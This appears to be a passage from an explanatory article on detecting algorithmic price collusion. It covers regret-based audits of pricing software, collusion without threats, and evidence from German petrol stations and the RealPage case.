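Demand records can help if they become available afterwards. In the simulated market, low demand in one period does not predict low demand in the next, so a firm that was only adapting would not change its output after a shock. A firm that overproduces for several periods is therefore not just adapting. Real demand shocks often last, and then punishment and adaptation would both produce several periods of low prices. To tell them apart, the investigator would have to show that prices stayed low after demand had recovered.

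### Measuring regret

Other researchers have stopped trying to identify the strategy and ask instead whether a firm could have earned more. Regret is the extra profit a firm would have made by choosing differently, looking back over what actually happened. Hartline, Long and Zhang (2024), in *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, propose that authorities audit calibrated regret, also called swap regret:

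$$R=\max_{\sigma}\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\left[u_t(\sigma(p_t))-u_t(p_t)\right].$$

Here $p_t$ is the price the firm charged in period $t$, and $u_t(p)$ is the profit it would have earned at price $p$, given rivals' prices that period. The rule $\sigma$ replaces each price with another, for example "whenever you charged 1.78, charge 1.60 instead". A firm passes if no such rule would have earned it much more. When all firms' regret vanishes over time, their prices approach a correlated equilibrium of the one-shot game, in which each firm's price is a best reply given what that price implies about rivals' prices.

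In the logit market, a firm charging 1.78 against a rival at 1.78 has a regret of about 0.032 per period, or 10 percent of its profit. When both firms charge the Nash price, neither has any regret.

The calculation keeps rivals' prices as they were, so it deliberately ignores any retaliation that a lower price would have provoked. Stephen Breyer, then an appeals court judge, observed in 1988 that courts can hardly order a firm to set prices without considering how competitors will react. The audit comes close to imposing that requirement, because a firm cannot excuse a high price by showing that undercutting would have started a price war.

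Retraining does take retaliation into account. Some simple strategies in the two-price market show the difference:

| Both firms' strategy | Punishes undercutting? | Gain from retraining one firm | Regret per period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always low | No | None | 0 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | Yes | None | 0.0304 |
| Always high | No | 0.0304 per period | 0.0304 |

Firms that play win-stay lose-shift and firms that always price high leave identical records as long as nobody deviates. Both fail the audit by the same amount, so the audit cannot tell them apart. Hartline's review *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) accepts this and presents the audit as a way to find both programs that make statistical mistakes and programs that have learned to retaliate.

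A simpler measure, external regret, compares a firm's profit with what it would have earned at one fixed price. Hartline, Long and Zhang show how a colluding firm could pass that test. In their example, one seller recognises customers who value the products little and charges them 0.30, while charging everyone else the collusive price of 0.66. No single price would have earned it more, because charging the two groups different prices is so profitable. Calibrated regret detects the collusion because the seller would have earned more by charging 0.60 whenever it charged 0.66.

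*Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) adds that a seller can steer some common learning algorithms to high prices while both sellers' external regret vanishes, even if neither seller has private information.

### What an audit needs to know

The main practical difficulty is that nobody observes what a firm would have sold at other prices. The 2024 proposal requires the firm's program to choose every price with some small probability and to record those probabilities. If the program charges a price 1 percent of the time, the auditor multiplies sales in the periods with that price by 100 and counts sales in other periods as zero. The resulting estimate of sales at that price is correct on average, but very noisy for rarely used prices. The auditor adds a margin for error, so a firm whose program has not tried other prices often enough fails the audit.

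The 2025 refinement also covers firms that never charge some prices. For each unused price, the auditor assumes the firm would have sold as much as it does at the nearest lower price it uses. This is the most it could have sold, so the firm has to show that its regret is low even under the assumption least favourable to it.

The guarantees require an enormous amount of data. For $k$ prices with a maximum of $\bar p$, a target regret of $r$, a smallest probability of $\underline\pi$ and an error probability of $\alpha$, a sufficient number of periods is

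$$T = 2\ln\!\left(\frac{2k^2}{\alpha}\right)\left(\frac{k\bar p}{r}\right)^2\left(\frac{1}{\underline\pi}+1\right)^2.$$

Hartline and colleagues tested the refined audit on Q-learners that had 19 prices up to 0.95 and explored 1 percent of the time. For a target regret of 0.006 and an error probability of 5 percent, the formula requires about 600 trillion periods of data. That figure is a worst-case guarantee, and their estimates were already informative after a million periods. Still, they concede that the method suits only markets with very frequent transactions.

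Hidden costs are a deeper problem, because a high price can be competitive for a firm with high costs. The auditor knows only a range for the firm's cost and uses the value in that range that gives the lowest regret. In the logit example, two firms that charge 1.78 at a true cost of 1 would pass with no regret if the auditor's range included a cost of 1.35.

The same thing happened in the simulation. The two sellers had costs of 0.10 and 0.20 and usually settled on prices of 0.60 and 0.65, above the best equilibrium prices of 0.50 and 0.55. The low-cost seller's estimated regret was about 0.012 at its true cost but only 0.003 at an assumed cost of 0.30. With a threshold of 0.006, that seller would fail the audit if the auditor knew its cost, but pass if the allowed range of costs included 0.30. Hartline and colleagues suggest investigating the industry to narrow the range, and requiring outside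 suppliers of pricing software to record the costs that firms enter.

Firms that pass may still respond to each other in complicated ways. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, prove that for a broad class of algorithms, there are games in which learners cannot have vanishing calibrated regret without generating useful information for one another. They conclude that rules against all implicit exchange of information, which they see in recent California and New York laws, would exclude algorithms that compete well. The proof constructs particular games and does not show that an ordinary pricing market is one of them. The result still gives investigators another reason not to treat correlated prices as proof of collusion.

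### High prices without threats

Ruling out punishment does not show that a market is competitive. *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* (Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues, 2024) proves that prices can stay high when neither seller's program contains an explicit threat. In its setup, one seller can use any learning algorithm whose external regret vanishes, while the other draws its prices from a fixed distribution and so never reacts.

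For example, suppose products are identical, production is free, the cheaper seller serves the only customer, and the highest possible price is 1. The unresponsive seller draws its price from a distribution in which the price exceeds $p$ with probability $0.37/p$, for any $p$ between 0.37 and 1.

1. If the learner charges 0.50, it makes the sale 74 percent of the time and earns 0.37 on average. If it charges 0.90, it makes the sale 41 percent of the time and again earns 0.37.
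2. Every price in the range earns the same, so a slight change in the distribution is enough to make a price just below 1 the learner's best choice.
3. The learner then makes 37 percent of sales at nearly 1. The other seller makes the remaining 63 percent at an average price of 0.58, which also earns it 0.37 per period.

The customer pays 0.74 on average, although competition would bring the price close to zero. This agrees with numerical evidence from Arunachaleswaran and colleagues that prices reach at least $2/e$, or about 0.74, of the monopoly price, though the bounds they prove are much smaller. They also show that the arrangement can be an equilibrium in the choice of algorithms, so that neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm.

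The unresponsive seller could win every sale for a while by charging just under the learner's price. It would gain nothing in the long run because the learner would learn to lower its own price. Ordinary adaptation therefore deters undercutting here, much as punishment would, except that the learner never gives up profit to harm its rival.

*Clarification of 'Algorithmic Collusion without Threats'* (Hartline, 2026) objects to the word "collusion" in the original paper's title, arguing that collusion needs at least two willing participants and that the learner is only responding sensibly to the demand it faces. Only the unresponsive seller is behaving non-competitively. That seller would fail a regret audit because it could have earned far more by undercutting the learner's actual prices. *Online Optimization Algorithms in Repeated Price Competition* (2024) similarly distinguishes anti-competitive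 pricing in general from the narrower case in which several firms jointly keep prices high.

The disagreement is partly about definitions. Harrington reserves "collusion" for strategies that reward firms for keeping prices high and punish them for departing. Abada and colleagues, as quoted by Ye, use a broader definition that covers any supracompetitive outcome learning algorithms produce without human design. Under Harrington's definition, a test that finds no punishment has not found collusion. But such tests can miss supracompetitive pricing, as Chica and colleagues note about their own locked-in Q-learners.

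### German petrol stations

The best-known field evidence comes from Germany, where pricing software for petrol stations became widely available in 2017. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Assad, Clark and colleagues (2024) studied how margins changed when stations adopted it. They did not know which stations had adopted it or when, so they inferred adoption from sudden changes in pricing behaviour that would be typical of such software. Most of these changes occurred around the time the software became widely available.

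Stations that adopt software may differ from those that don't. For example, a station might adopt it because local conditions are already improving, which would make the software look more effective than it is. Assad and colleagues therefore used adoption decisions at brand headquarters to predict adoption by individual stations. This works if headquarters' decisions affect a station's margins only through its use of the software.

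A 2020 working-paper version by Assad and co-authors gives these estimates:

| Market | Change in margins |
|---|---|
| Stations with local competitors, after adoption | +9% |
| Stations without local competitors, after adoption | No increase |
| Two-station markets, one station adopts | No change |
| Two-station markets, both adopt | +28% |

Margins rose in two-station markets only when both stations had adopted the software, and they did not rise at stations without competitors. This suggests that the increase comes from how the two programs interact. If the software had only estimated demand better, stations without competitors should have benefited too, and if it raised margins by itself, a single adopter in a two-station market should have shown some effect. A simple fall in costs is also an unlikely explanation, because its effect would not depend on whether both stations had adopted.

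Learned punishment would produce this pattern, but so would several other mechanisms, and the margins cannot show which one did. Two programs might experiment in parallel, like Hansen and colleagues' firms, or their errors might become linked. A programmer might have written a rule that matches a rival's cuts within minutes, in which case the response was not learned. Competing stations might also buy their pricing software from the same supplier, and Clark and Ershov (2023), in *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, discuss collusion among firms that do this.

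An investigator with detailed price records and wholesale fuel costs could narrow the possibilities by comparing each station's reply to a rival's price cut with its best response, and checking how long prices stayed low. Punishment is hard to identify in petrol prices, though, because they often fall and recover anyway in Edgeworth cycles, like those in Klein's simulations with 25 prices. The most useful episodes would be cuts that interrupt a station's usual cycle when costs and demand have not changed, especially if the same reply to such cuts appears only after both stations have adopted the software.

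Other disputes over pricing software do not depend on learned behaviour. In 2024 the US Department of Justice sued RealPage, which supplies rent-setting software to landlords, alleging that landlords used the software to share confidential information and align their rents. An investigator who can document such an exchange has evidence of communication, which US courts generally require for liability, and does not need to establish whether the software learned to punish.
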